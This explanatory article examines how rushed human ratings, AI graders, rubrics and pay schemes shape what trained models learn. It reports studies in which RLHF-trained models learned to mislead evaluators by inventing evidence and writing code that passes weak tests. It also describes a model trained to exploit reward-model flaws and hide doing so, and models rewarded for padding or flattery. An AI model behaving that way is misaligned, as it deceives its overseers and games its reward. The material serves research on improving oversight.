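Anthropic tested its automated check on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. An employee had denied each action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test would not include a harmful action that an employee approved and nobody noticed. Anthropic also says that some accounts have agreed to let it use their data for training, but it doesn't say in its posts whether an approval in those sessions counts as a sign of good work.

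Approvals could also affect training indirectly. A company that trained an agent on its own merged code would be using its reviewers' approvals as a quality filter, even if nobody thought of them as ratings. At the company that doubled its output, about a third of the latest pull requests had received no human review.

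## What does a model learn from hurried ratings?

Paid ratings and users' approvals can both end up as training data, and some of them will come from people who didn't read closely. The damage depends on how many judgments are careless and on how people choose when they don't read closely. A developer can mostly overcome random clicks with more data, but if careless raters all choose the longer answer, the model learns to write longer answers, and more data won't fix that.

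### Random clicks

Let $\eta$ be the share of comparisons that a rater in the model by Liu, Wang and colleagues judges carefully rather than at random. If a careful rater picks the better of two answers with probability $p$, the chance that a label favors the better answer is

$$P = \eta p + \frac{1-\eta}{2}$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.6$, this is 0.54 + 0.20 = 0.74. The better answer wins 74 percent of the time instead of 90. A reward model fitted to enough of these labels still ranks the two answers correctly, but it underestimates the gap between them as about 1.0 instead of 2.2 on the Bradley-Terry scale.

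Subtracting one half from both sides gives $P - \tfrac12 = \eta\,(p - \tfrac12)$, so carelessness multiplies the better answer's lead by $\eta$. Random error in an average falls with the square root of the number of labels, so a developer needs about $1/\eta^2$ times as many labels to detect the smaller lead equally well, or 2.8 times as many when $\eta = 0.6$. This rule works best for close comparisons, and clearer ones need a larger increase. When $p = 0.9$, the majority of three careful raters is right about 97 percent of the time, and matching that takes 13 raters with $\eta = 0.6$.

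Developers can also correct for random errors during training. A coin flip gives the right answer half the time, so a rater who flips a coin 40 percent of the time in effect reverses 20 percent of the labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of direct preference optimization that subtracts the expected contribution of the reversed labels, then divides the result by $1 - 2\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the share of reversed labels. This divisor equals $\eta$. The correction fails at $\epsilon = 0.5$, where all the labels are coin flips. It restores the size of the score gap but not the lost information, so the developer still needs the extra labels.

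An experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) suggests that reward learning can still work with a lot of random noise in the labels. Noise changed 33.6 percent of 300,000 labels, and the results still followed the trend predicted by the paper's theory, though slightly less closely. The paper suggests that noisy labels require larger samples to show the trend clearly. With a fixed amount of data, noise can make models worse. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite experiments on summarization and dialogue in which models trained on noisier labels performed worse.

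### A shared shortcut

Now suppose that careless raters always choose the longer answer. There is some evidence that they tend to. When the better answer is shorter, only careful raters choose it, so the chance that a label favors it is $\eta p$. With $p = 0.7$ and $\eta = 0.6$, that chance is 0.42, so a label is more likely to favor the worse answer. The table uses these values throughout.

| What careless raters do | Labels that favor the better answer | Score gap the reward model learns |
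|---|---|---|
| There are no careless raters | 70% | 0.85 |
| Flip a coin | 62% | 0.49 |
| Choose the longer answer, which is better | 82% | 1.52 |
| Choose the longer answer, which is worse | 42% | −0.32 |

In the last row, collecting more labels makes the majority vote less accurate. A single rater picks the better answer 42 percent of the time, a majority of 11 raters 29 percent, and a majority of 101 about 5 percent. The ranking reverses whenever $\eta$, the share of comparisons read carefully, is below $1/(2p)$, which is 71 percent here.

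A developer might not notice, because raters who always choose the longer answer can get better agreement scores than raters who guess, as in the earlier example. Choosing by length may still be more harmful than guessing, because a model can then earn a higher score by adding words without improving the answer.

The correction for reversed labels doesn't solve this, since it assumes the same share of labels is wrong whatever the answers look like. A developer who knew the shortcut was length could adjust for it, but raters may share shortcuts that nobody has identified.

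### How training magnifies a small bias

A shortcut that changes only a few labels can still affect the trained model. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) give an example in which raters make 20 percent of their judgments under strain, which makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a certain kind of answer. Across all judgments, the preference for that kind of answer rises by 3 points, say from 50 to 53 percent, and its score rises by about 0.12 relative to the alternative.

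The language model then trains against that score. If training reaches its ideal end point, a score advantage of $\Delta r$ multiplies the odds of the favored answer by

$$e^{\Delta r/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With $\tau = 0.1$, an advantage of 0.12 makes the odds 3.3 times as high. With $\tau = 0.05$, it makes them 11 times as high. (These values of $\tau$ are only for illustration.) A 3-point change in what raters prefer can therefore become a large change in what the model writes.

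Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also show that raters who work under the same conditions provide less information than the same number of independent raters. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their labels are about as informative as those of 48 independent raters.

Their paper proposes a hypothesis, without data showing that strain changes real raters' preferences in this way. It is mainly about distress, such as the effect of reading disturbing material all day, so applying its arithmetic to hurry is our inference. They also point out that a favored feature won't always become more common, because that depends on whether answers with it score higher on average among the answers the model gives. If long answers often ramble, for example, and careful raters mark them down enough, the model may not get wordier.

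### Wen's experiment on misled evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of whether this training misleads people, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained language models with ordinary RLHF methods and measured how well people could judge the outputs before and after training.

In one task, a model read a story of about 5,000 *tokens* (words or pieces of words), chose one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers and editors, could consult the story but had only three minutes to decide which answer was right. Reading the whole story would take about 15 minutes at 250 words a minute, so they could only search it for relevant passages. In the other task, a model wrote a program to solve a hard coding problem. Ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes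 to decide whether it worked, and they could write and run their own tests.

Wen and colleagues trained the models on three different rewards:

- One reward model for the story task learned from people whom earlier researchers had asked to do their best, without a time limit.
- Another reward model for the story task learned from visitors' votes on Chatbot Arena.
- For programming, the reward was passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

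After training, the models' outputs got more approvals from evaluators in all three settings but were hardly more accurate. In the table, the false approval rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, measured on questions the models got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
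| Story, untimed judgments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first setting, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The trained story models were better at inventing evidence and at arguing consistently for a wrong answer. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed the full set. As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether the answers were correct. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

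The evaluators had good reason to try hard. A correct verdict paid $3 instead of $1.50 on a story question, and $9 instead of $1 on a program when given with full confidence. They used the full three minutes on the story questions both before and after the model's training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540). Their mistakes therefore probably came from a lack of time or ability, not motivation. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit, so we can't separate those two causes.

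The first row also seems to show that this problem can occur without hurried labels, since the reward model there learned from people who had as long as they wanted. Later work on the experiment makes this result harder to interpret.

### What went wrong in the story task

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports a rerun of the experiment, which they had originally planned to build on. Their trained models gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98 percent of the time. Looking for the reason, they found that the training code cut each story off so early that the model saw only a small part of it. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that 86 to 88 percent of the questions had become unanswerable. The reward model didn't see the story at all and scored the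 argument using only the question, the two answers and the argument itself.

In most cases, the language model couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognize one, so training could only improve how convincing the argument sounded.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the language model reason before answering. They tested only the setting with Chatbot Arena votes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50 percent in the original.

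They also kept the newer model but cut the stories again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance. Chandna and colleagues count this as a failure to reproduce the original problem because the score went up without accuracy going down, which seems too strict. Wen and colleagues' main claim was that approval rose while accuracy barely changed, and a model with a rising score and flat accuracy could still have become more misleading. Finding out would require human evaluators, and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat that part of the study.

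Wen and colleagues defended the design in a reply included in the version of the critique on LessWrong, an online forum. They said they had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, because people with little time can't check a long source for every answer. They also said that many developers cut long texts to save computing power.

This is a reasonable thing to study, but it makes the result narrower than it first appeared. The untimed judges may have been careful, but the reward model trained on their judgments could not check anything. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether slower, better-informed ratings would solve the problem, though it does suggest what happens when the source of the reward has no access to the facts. A rater with five minutes to check a long document may be in a similar position, though that is an inference.

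The programming result is better supported. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect. Programming is also the setting closest to hurried review, because its reward copied real evaluators' shortcut of running a couple of easy tests and stopping.

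### Do stronger models mislead people more?

The corrected story experiment is encouraging on this point, because a model that can find the right answer has less need to disguise a wrong one. Training reduced wrong answers from 51 in 100 to 28. In the original experiment, the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose from 46.7 to 70.2 percent. Even if evaluators had become that easy to mislead in the corrected experiment, they would have approved about 20 wrong answers per 100 after training, down from 24 before.

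However, this works only on questions the model can answer. On harder ones, a stronger model may argue better for a wrong answer, and people may find the error harder to spot. Chandna and colleagues say that training on users' feedback has already led to misleading behavior in commercial systems, but they doubt that we can learn much from the original study about training on the judgments of hired annotators.

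Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, also released a model deliberately trained to exploit flaws in reward models and to conceal doing so, so that others could practice detecting such behavior. It shows that the behavior is possible, but it isn't evidence that careless ratings alone would produce it. Testing that would require repeating Wen and colleagues' human evaluations with a current model, complete source texts, and labels from raters with different time limits.

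### Making answers quicker to check

Developers can also try to train models to write answers that a busy person can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tested this at OpenAI with grade-school math in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They first trained a model only to get the right final answer. It became much more accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became almost unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as this training went on.

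They then tried giving models different roles. A small model, the *verifier*, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger model, the *prover*, has to write solutions that the verifier accepts, sometimes correct ones and sometimes wrong ones. The verifier then trains on both kinds, and the process repeats. A small verifier that has trained on many tricks accepts a correct solution only if it is clear.

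The method worked for both people and the small model. Over successive rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the solutions meant to be correct. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's and were right much more often. The deliberately wrong solutions became harder to catch, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

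Training a model to write clearer solutions made it less accurate, a trade-off called the *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the original accuracy figures as about 60 percent for the model trained to write checkable solutions and 80 percent for the one trained only to be correct.

Whether a clearer but less accurate model is worthwhile depends on how much the checking improves. Suppose nobody can follow the more accurate model's solutions, so a hurried overseer approves all of them, including the 20 in 100 that are wrong. The clearer model gets 40 in 100 wrong, but if the overseer catches 90 percent of those mistakes, only 4 get through. Fewer mistakes get through with the clearer model as long as the overseer catches more than half of them, but it also solves 20 fewer problems.

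Kim and Lee may have found a way to avoid most of this trade-off. They train one model to solve the problem and a second, the *translator*, to rewrite the solution in a form that is easy to check, with the same final answer. In their test, accuracy was 57.0 percent before translation and 56.9 percent after. A model trained with a method similar to the original got only 22.3 percent of problems right. They used much smaller models than OpenAI did and didn't test the solutions on people. They report that the translations became shorter and better structured, which is promising but doesn't show that a person with 45 seconds would judge them more accurately.

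Both methods need training problems with known answers. If clarity learned from math carried over to legal or medical answers, it could help raters with the answers they find hardest to check, but neither study tested this.

### Giving the reviewer the expected answer

A model may also learn to avoid correct answers that look wrong at first glance. Political scientists have described a similar problem in courts. In a *summary reversal*, the US Supreme Court overturns a lower court's ruling without full written arguments or a hearing. Vladeck, in *Bonus 232*, counted eight before the end of the term that began in October 2025, compared with two in the previous term and none in the one before that.

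*Reviewing fast or slow* (Hirsch, Kastellec and Taboni, 2025) presents a mathematical model of how this affects lower courts. The higher court sees the ruling but not the facts of the case. It can let the ruling stand, reverse it without learning the facts, or spend the effort on a full review and learn them. It doesn't know whether the lower court shares its views, so it is suspicious of rulings that a court with different views would favor. The lower court knows the facts and dislikes being reversed.

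A full review does no harm to a lower court that shares the higher court's views, because the higher court will reverse only rulings it would consider wrong. But a summary reversal can overturn a ruling the higher court would have agreed with if it had known the facts. To avoid this, the lower court may give the ruling that looks less suspicious, even though both courts would consider it wrong. Hirsch and colleagues call this *pandering*.

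For example, suppose both courts think a police search is unlawful if it scores above 67 on a 100-point scale of intrusiveness. If the lower court rules a search unlawful, there is a 20 percent chance of a summary reversal. If it wrongly rules the search lawful, there is a 5 percent chance that a full review will expose the mistake. Ruling correctly makes the right outcome 75 points more likely (80 percent instead of 5), but it also makes a reversal 15 points more likely. If the lower court minds a reversal as much as a 50-point mistake, it will pander whenever

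$$0.75\,(x - 67) < 0.15 \times 50$$

where $x$ is the score of the search. That covers every search between 67 and 77. The lower court will call these searches lawful, even though neither court believes they are.

In the model, pandering gets worse when full review is more burdensome, as it would be for a busier court. But quick reversals also make lower courts with different views follow the higher court more often. Hirsch and colleagues find that the higher court gains overall if full review is burdensome enough. It can lose if full review is easy, its own views are fairly moderate and the lower court's views are far from them. Harsher penalties for being reversed can either reduce pandering or increase it. These results are theoretical, and the paper doesn't test them on real rulings.

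Applying these findings to AI is an inference, but the mechanism doesn't require a model to fear rejection. Training makes rejected answers less likely, whatever the reason for the rejection. Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 10,000, and a test for it is right 99 percent of the time for both sick and healthy people. A user asks how likely someone who tests positive is to have the disease. The correct answer is about 1 percent, because healthy people with false positives far outnumber the sick. A rater who doesn't have time to work this out may well prefer an answer of 99 percent.

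This is another shared shortcut, in which raters choose the answer they expected. If 60 percent of raters check the calculation and 80 percent of those get it right, raters choose the correct answer only 48 percent of the time. Training on these labels would push a model toward the wrong answer, even if it could already do the calculation.

Unlike the Supreme Court in the model, a developer can commit to a rule before raters see any answers. The court might do better if it could commit to using summary reversals less often, but once a suspicious ruling arrives, it has no reason not to use one. A developer could, for example, forbid raters to reject a surprising answer until they have checked it. A rater with five minutes per task would then often have to skip the question rather than reject the answer.

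## Do AI graders avoid the problem?

An AI grader doesn't get tired or bored, and it doesn't lose pay by reading slowly. A current model could probably work out the 1 percent answer to the disease question in seconds. But every word a grader reads or writes costs the developer money, so somebody still has to decide how much to spend on grading each answer. Developers also train graders to do well on a measure that often comes from people's hurried judgments.

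### Graders learn to match labels

Some graders are reward models fitted to raters' choices. Others are language models that write out their reasoning and then give a verdict. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the main way to train the second kind. The grader compares two answers and gets a reward if its verdict matches the stored label. Any explanation the rater gave does not affect the reward, so a grader that picks the better answer because it is longer gets the same reward as one that found the error in the other answer.

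The labels don't have to come from people. *J1* (2025) rewards a grader for correct verdicts and for giving the same verdict when the two answers swap places. Some of its training pairs come from problems with checkable answers. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a "gold-standard" model supplies the labels, so the new grader can pick up that model's habits.

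*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) traced shortcuts from human labels into reward models. It examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one of the two answers used lists, people had chosen it 65.5 percent of the time, compared with 54.4 percent when only one used a lot of jargon.

The researchers then wrote pairs of answers that differed mainly in length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness, and compared the reward models' choices with the majority vote of three people. The models' choices differed from the majority vote on about 39 percent of all pairs, and on more than half of the pairs that differed in jargon or vagueness. Lists were an exception, because the models strongly favored them and, on these pairs, so did people.

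A slight preference in the labels can become a strong one even if training works as intended. If people choose jargon 54.4 percent of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula gives jargon a bonus of about 0.18. When two answers are otherwise equal, the one with jargon then always scores higher.

Developers can correct some of this. When Bharadwaj and colleagues added training examples in which the padded or vague answer loses, disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. Length is hard to correct for because longer answers are sometimes better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment in which correcting for length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people favored the longer answer.

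### Length, style, position and self-preference

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five graders pairs of answers that deserved a tie. Each score below is the share of pairs in which the grader chose the formatted or longer answer minus the share in which it chose the other, so zero means no preference.

| Grader | Formatted over plain text | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
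| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

Four of the five graders chose the formatted version 73 to 97 percent of the time, while two people who judged 30 of these pairs chose it only 57 percent of the time. Some preference for formatting may be reasonable, since it can make an answer easier to read. The length scores come from 50 pairs each, so the small negative ones could be due to chance. When the longer answer was also more complete, every grader picked it at least 88 percent of the time. All five graders are models from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may differ.

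Studies from 2023 and 2024 found that graders often favored an answer because of its position. Soumik found almost no position bias (0.04 at most), but that test used two identical answers, which a grader can easily call a tie. Position could still matter when the answers are different but close in quality. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) swapped the order of answers in ordinary pairs and found that Qwen3 4B, a small open model, kept its verdict 83 percent of the time without written reasoning and 91 percent with it.

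Earlier studies also reported that graders favor their own outputs. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) points out that a grader that got a question wrong is also likely to misjudge other models' answers to it. Suppose a grader votes for its own wrong answer over a correct one 40 percent of the time, and for another model's wrong answer 36 percent of the time. Only the 4-point difference is favoritism. Correcting for this removed about 90 percent of the measured self-preference, though some remained, including in several of the larger models tested.

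The problem can still be serious in practice. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), AI graders and specialist physicians compared the same answers without knowing which model wrote them. The graders generally agreed with the physicians about the best model but not about the order of the rest. GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own answers, and its rankings had a correlation of −0.20 with the physicians'. With five models, that would mean agreeing on the order of only 4 of the 10 pairs. The comparison lacks Roytburg's correction, so poor medical judgment, rather than favoritism, may explain some of these results.

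### Do graders agree with experts?

On many tasks, the best AI graders now agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. For *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.57 with one another, and GPT-6 Astra's had a correlation of 0.59 with theirs. In law and finance, *PRBench* (2025) measured agreement on whether an answer met each rubric item, and got about 0.60 between o4-mini and experts and 0.59 between two experts.

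The experts' disagreement with each other limits how high a grader's correlation with them can be, so 0.59 is better than it sounds. If each expert's score is a shared view plus independent personal variation, a single expert's scores correlate with the shared view at about 0.75, and GPT-6 Astra's at about 0.78. The shared view can still be wrong, especially if the same polish impresses everyone. GPT-6 Astra matched the experts on every dimension except soundness, which the experts also agreed on least and which probably takes the most checking.

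AI graders also have weaknesses that people don't seem to share. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) removed, added or altered single facts in doctors' notes, then had graders score the intact and faulty notes against a transcript of the consultation. When the faulty note contained an added or altered fact, graders scored it below the intact one in 79 to 94 percent of pairs. When a fact was missing, they did so in only 50 to 63 percent, where guessing would give 50. In a separate study cited in the paper, physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors.

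Rewording the instructions and taking a vote among several verdicts didn't help much. The model did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The better of two such methods still flagged only 37 percent of the notes with omissions, and it also flagged 6 percent of the intact ones.

### What does more reasoning buy?

Letting an AI grader write more reasoning before its verdict is the closest equivalent to giving a human judge more time. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on recordings of AI agents doing 305 long computer tasks. Trained people spent 5 to 20 hours on each recording, marking which subgoals the agent had completed and which were impossible in that environment. The table shows how well GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced their labels. The feasibility score runs from 0 to 100 and is lower when the model marks possible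 subgoals as impossible or impossible ones as possible.

| Reasoning effort | Subgoals judged correctly | Feasibility score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 67.5 | $0.62 |
| Low | 89.1% | 65.9 | $0.63 |
| Medium | 92.9% | 64.1 | $0.65 |
| High | 93.7% | 65.8 | $0.68 |
| Maximum | 94.1% | 61.9 | $0.82 |
| Human | 95.6% | 91.6 | 5 to 20 hours of work |

Going from no reasoning to medium effort added 9 points and cost only about 3 cents more, because most of the cost is for reading the recording. Maximum effort added another 1.2 points for 17 cents more.

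More reasoning made the grader's feasibility judgments worse, mainly by making it more lenient. People marked 15.3 percent as infeasible, while the grader marked 9.7 percent without reasoning and 5.1 percent at maximum reasoning effort. Two people working independently agreed well about feasibility, so the partial subjectivity that Wang and colleagues suspect can't be the whole explanation.

Reasoning seems to help smaller graders more with math and coding than with safety questions. In the study by Jayarao and colleagues, it raised Qwen3 4B's accuracy on math and coding comparisons from 77 to 96 percent, but took about two and a half times the computation. On safety questions, it raised accuracy only from 84 to 88 percent, while the model reached 95 percent with a written rubric and no reasoning. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in other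 Qwen3 graders, with some losses in accuracy on safety and knowledge questions. In the cases the researchers read, longer reasoning sometimes introduced irrelevant considerations.

The gains from reasoning also level off when the grader can't find the evidence. *PlaylistEval* (2026) tests graders on very long video. Some reasoning raised accuracy from 51.7 to 59.2 percent, but high reasoning effort raised it only to 59.7.

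This resembles what happened at the patent office, where extra hours improved decisions on secondary patents but not on patents for active ingredients. More time seems to help most when there is something left to work out, and it doesn't correct a wrong idea of what a good answer looks like.

An AI grader's developer may be under pressure even though the grader isn't. Scoring a million recordings like those in the table at maximum rather than medium effort would cost about $170,000 more. To address this, Zhang and colleagues train a program to identify which comparisons need reasoning and use the cheaper mode for the rest. Levy defends a similar practice in which courts give some cases more attention than others. Both approaches risk missing a hard case that looks easy.

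### Do people check less when an AI helps them?

An AI can point out possible faults to a human rater instead of replacing the rater. The best-known early test of this is *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, then trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs. It caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than other contractors did, even though those contractors typically spent 50 minutes on each program. CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who started from its comments caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer that didn't exist.

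Contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments, so they weren't simply accepting everything it wrote. They added their own less often, perhaps because they searched less hard for other faults or because few were left. CriticGPT had also been trained on contractors' ratings of its critiques, so it could have been rewarded for complaints that were plausible but wrong. The inserted bugs reduced this risk by giving contractors a known fault to look for.

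*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) provides clearer evidence of over-reliance. Raters checked the facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini, with different kinds of help from an AI fact-checker. Raters who saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict did better than unaided raters where it was right but worse where it was wrong. Showing raters only search results and quotations raised their accuracy from 71 to 79 percent where the fact-checker was right, and didn't lower it where the fact-checker was wrong.

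The best arrangement kept the AI's verdict when the AI was confident and gave the other sentences to people who saw only the evidence. It was 91.3 percent accurate, compared with 87.7 percent for the AI alone. But when raters from the same pool had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than they were unaided.

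Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found that people benefit mostly by adopting an AI's correct answers. On questions where GPT-5-mini had low confidence, seeing its two most likely answers raised people's accuracy from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, barely above the AI's 37.7 percent. On questions the AI got wrong, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

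Over-reliance doesn't always outweigh the benefit of AI assistance. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court filings met legal requirements. Reviewers with an AI assistant accepted some of its mistakes but caught most, and became more accurate overall. It's more important for an organization to know whether its reviewers can still find the faults that the AI misses, which overall accuracy doesn't measure.

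### Rubrics and what is easy to score

An expert-written rubric moves much of the effort from judging each answer to designing the test. Suppose a lawyer earning $400 an hour spends two hours on a rubric that a model then applies to 10,000 answers. The lawyer's time costs 8 cents per answer, so taking four hours to write the rubric more carefully adds only another 8 cents per answer.

The expert's contribution seems to matter. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites a test on 1,147 difficult comparisons in which replacing model-written rubrics with human-written ones improved accuracy by 27 percent on average. The survey also warns that a poor model-written rubric can be worse than none.

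Rubrics can also favor qualities that are easy to score. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) found that agreement between AI graders and people was about 20 points higher when each criterion was scored yes or no than when partial credit was possible. That is a good reason to write yes-or-no criteria, but they can't record that a legal argument is partly convincing. If a rubric for a legal memo has nine criteria for facts and citations and one for whether the argument holds together, a memo with a useless argument can score 9 out of 10, while a persuasive one that leaves out two minor citations scores 8.

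There is some evidence of this in law. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, concludes that a rubric written for the specific task improves agreement between AI and human graders more than anything else does. But it reports a study in which attorneys ranked answers written at three levels of quality, and comparing the answers directly recovered that order better than rubric scores did. The review still recommends rubrics as the default because they let people check how a grade was reached. A developer could use both methods and have an expert read the answers on which they disagree.

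## Can bonuses and hidden tests make raters careful?

AI graders often learn from labels that people supply, so a developer that uses them still needs some careful raters. Paying more doesn't seem to be a very good way to get them. In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009), Winter Mason and Duncan Watts varied the pay for short tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. People who earned more per task did more tasks, but they weren't more accurate. They also thought their work was worth more, so the higher rate apparently didn't motivate them to try harder.

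This fits the earlier rule that careful review is worthwhile only when the expected loss from missing a fault exceeds the value of the time it takes. A higher rate per task increases that loss only if careless raters are likely to lose the job, and it can also make careful review less attractive. Suppose a comparison pays $1, and a rater can skim it in 2 minutes or check it properly in 12. In the extra 10 minutes, the rater could skim five more comparisons, so checking properly costs them $5, or $10 if the developer doubles the rate.

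Paying for accuracy works better, at least on some tasks. Chien-Ju Ho and three colleagues tested this in randomized experiments on Mechanical Turk (*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, 2015). Bonuses for accurate work improved proofreading, for example. The exact score needed to earn the bonus mattered little, but the bonus had to be large enough for people to notice. On other tasks, bonuses didn't improve quality, apparently because trying harder didn't help.

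By the same logic, a bonus might help a pharmacist who has been skimming answers about drug safety, but not a rater with no medical training. This is an inference, though Wen and colleagues' experiment on misled evaluators gives it some support. Evaluators had three minutes to search a long story and earned twice as much for judging an answer about it correctly as for judging it incorrectly, yet they still accepted many wrong answers.

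### The contract problem

To pay for accuracy, a developer first has to measure it. Liu, Wang and colleagues, whose model of careless raters appeared earlier, describe the problem as a sequence of decisions:

1. The developer offers a contract that says how pay will depend on the inspected answers.
2. The rater decides whether to accept it and what share of the comparisons, $\eta$, to judge carefully.
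3. The developer, who can't see $\eta$, inspects $n$ answers and passes or fails each one.
4. The developer pays according to the results.

The rater wants to maximize $G(w) - E(\eta)$, where $G(w)$ is how much the rater values the payment $w$ and $E(\eta)$ is the burden of the effort $\eta$. The developer wants to maximize $\mu(\eta) - w$, the value of the labels minus the payment. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare each contract with the best one the developer could offer if it could see $\eta$. The gap between the two is how much the developer loses by not being able to observe the rater's effort.

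If raters didn't mind risk, this gap could be zero even with a single inspected answer. Say the burden of a week's careful reading is worth $100\eta^2$ dollars, and an inspected answer passes with probability $(1+0.9\eta)/2$. A fully careful rater then passes 95 percent of the time, and someone who clicks at random passes half the time. If the developer inspects one answer and pays $400 when it passes, the rater's expected gain after effort is

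$$400 \times \frac{1+0.9\eta}{2} - 100\eta^2 \;=\; 200 + 180\eta - 100\eta^2$$

This is highest at $\eta = 0.9$, so the rater will choose to read 90 percent of the comparisons carefully.

This rater will still fail the check about one week in ten and lose $400 through bad luck. Most people who depend on the income would want higher base pay to accept that risk. The developer can reduce the risk by inspecting more answers and paying $400 times the share that pass. The reward for care stays the same, but the standard deviation of weekly pay falls from $117 with one inspected answer to about $12 with 100.

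### Comparing raters with experts or with themselves

The usual way to check a rater's choice is to have an expert judge the same answers. This works badly when the choice is close. If 70 percent of careful people prefer one of two answers, a careful rater and a careful expert will agree only 58 percent of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$). Someone clicking at random will agree with the expert almost as often, 50 percent of the time.

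Liu, Wang and colleagues instead suggest repeating some comparisons to see whether each rater gives the same answer. Raters with unusual tastes can pass this *self-consistency* check as long as their tastes are stable, and the developer doesn't have to hire experts.

The table compares a fully careful rater with one who is careful 80 percent of the time and otherwise guesses. It assumes careful raters repeat their choices 95 percent of the time. The last column is a rough estimate of how many checks would keep the risk of misjudging either rater at 5 percent.

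| Check | Fully careful rater passes | 80% careful rater passes | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, people split 70–30 | 58% | 56.4% | about 10,000 |
| Expert, people split 95–5 | 90.5% | 82.4% | about 190 |
| Rater's own earlier choice | 95% | 86% | about 110 |

Real datasets mix close and clear choices. On three of the four preference datasets that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined, even an ideal expert check required inspecting roughly 100 to 500 answers. On the fourth, where most choices were clear, it required far fewer. A rater might produce 1,000 labels a week, so the developer would have to pay experts to redo a large part of the work. The developer could hire the experts as raters instead, but their work would also need checking.

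Checking self-consistency takes less work, since 110 repeated comparisons would add only 11 percent to that rater's workload. But the method assumes that careless raters choose at random. A rater who always picks the longer answer will make the same choice both times and pass every check. Under the $400 contract, that rater would earn $400 a week without reading anything, while the rater who reads 90 percent of the comparisons carefully would average $362. Raters who remember their earlier choice, or who ask a chatbot that gives the same verdict twice, would also score well on the checks.

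This seems to me a serious weakness, because shared shortcuts do more damage in training than other kinds of carelessness. Self-consistency helps find people who click at random, but a developer shouldn't base much of anyone's pay on it alone.

### Why more inspection helps less than expected

Many companies pay a bonus to raters who reach a pass mark. By ordinary statistics, this test should soon become very accurate as the number of inspected answers, $n$, grows, because luck averages out. If a rater's care is fixed and well above the pass mark, the chance of failing through bad luck shrinks exponentially with $n$.

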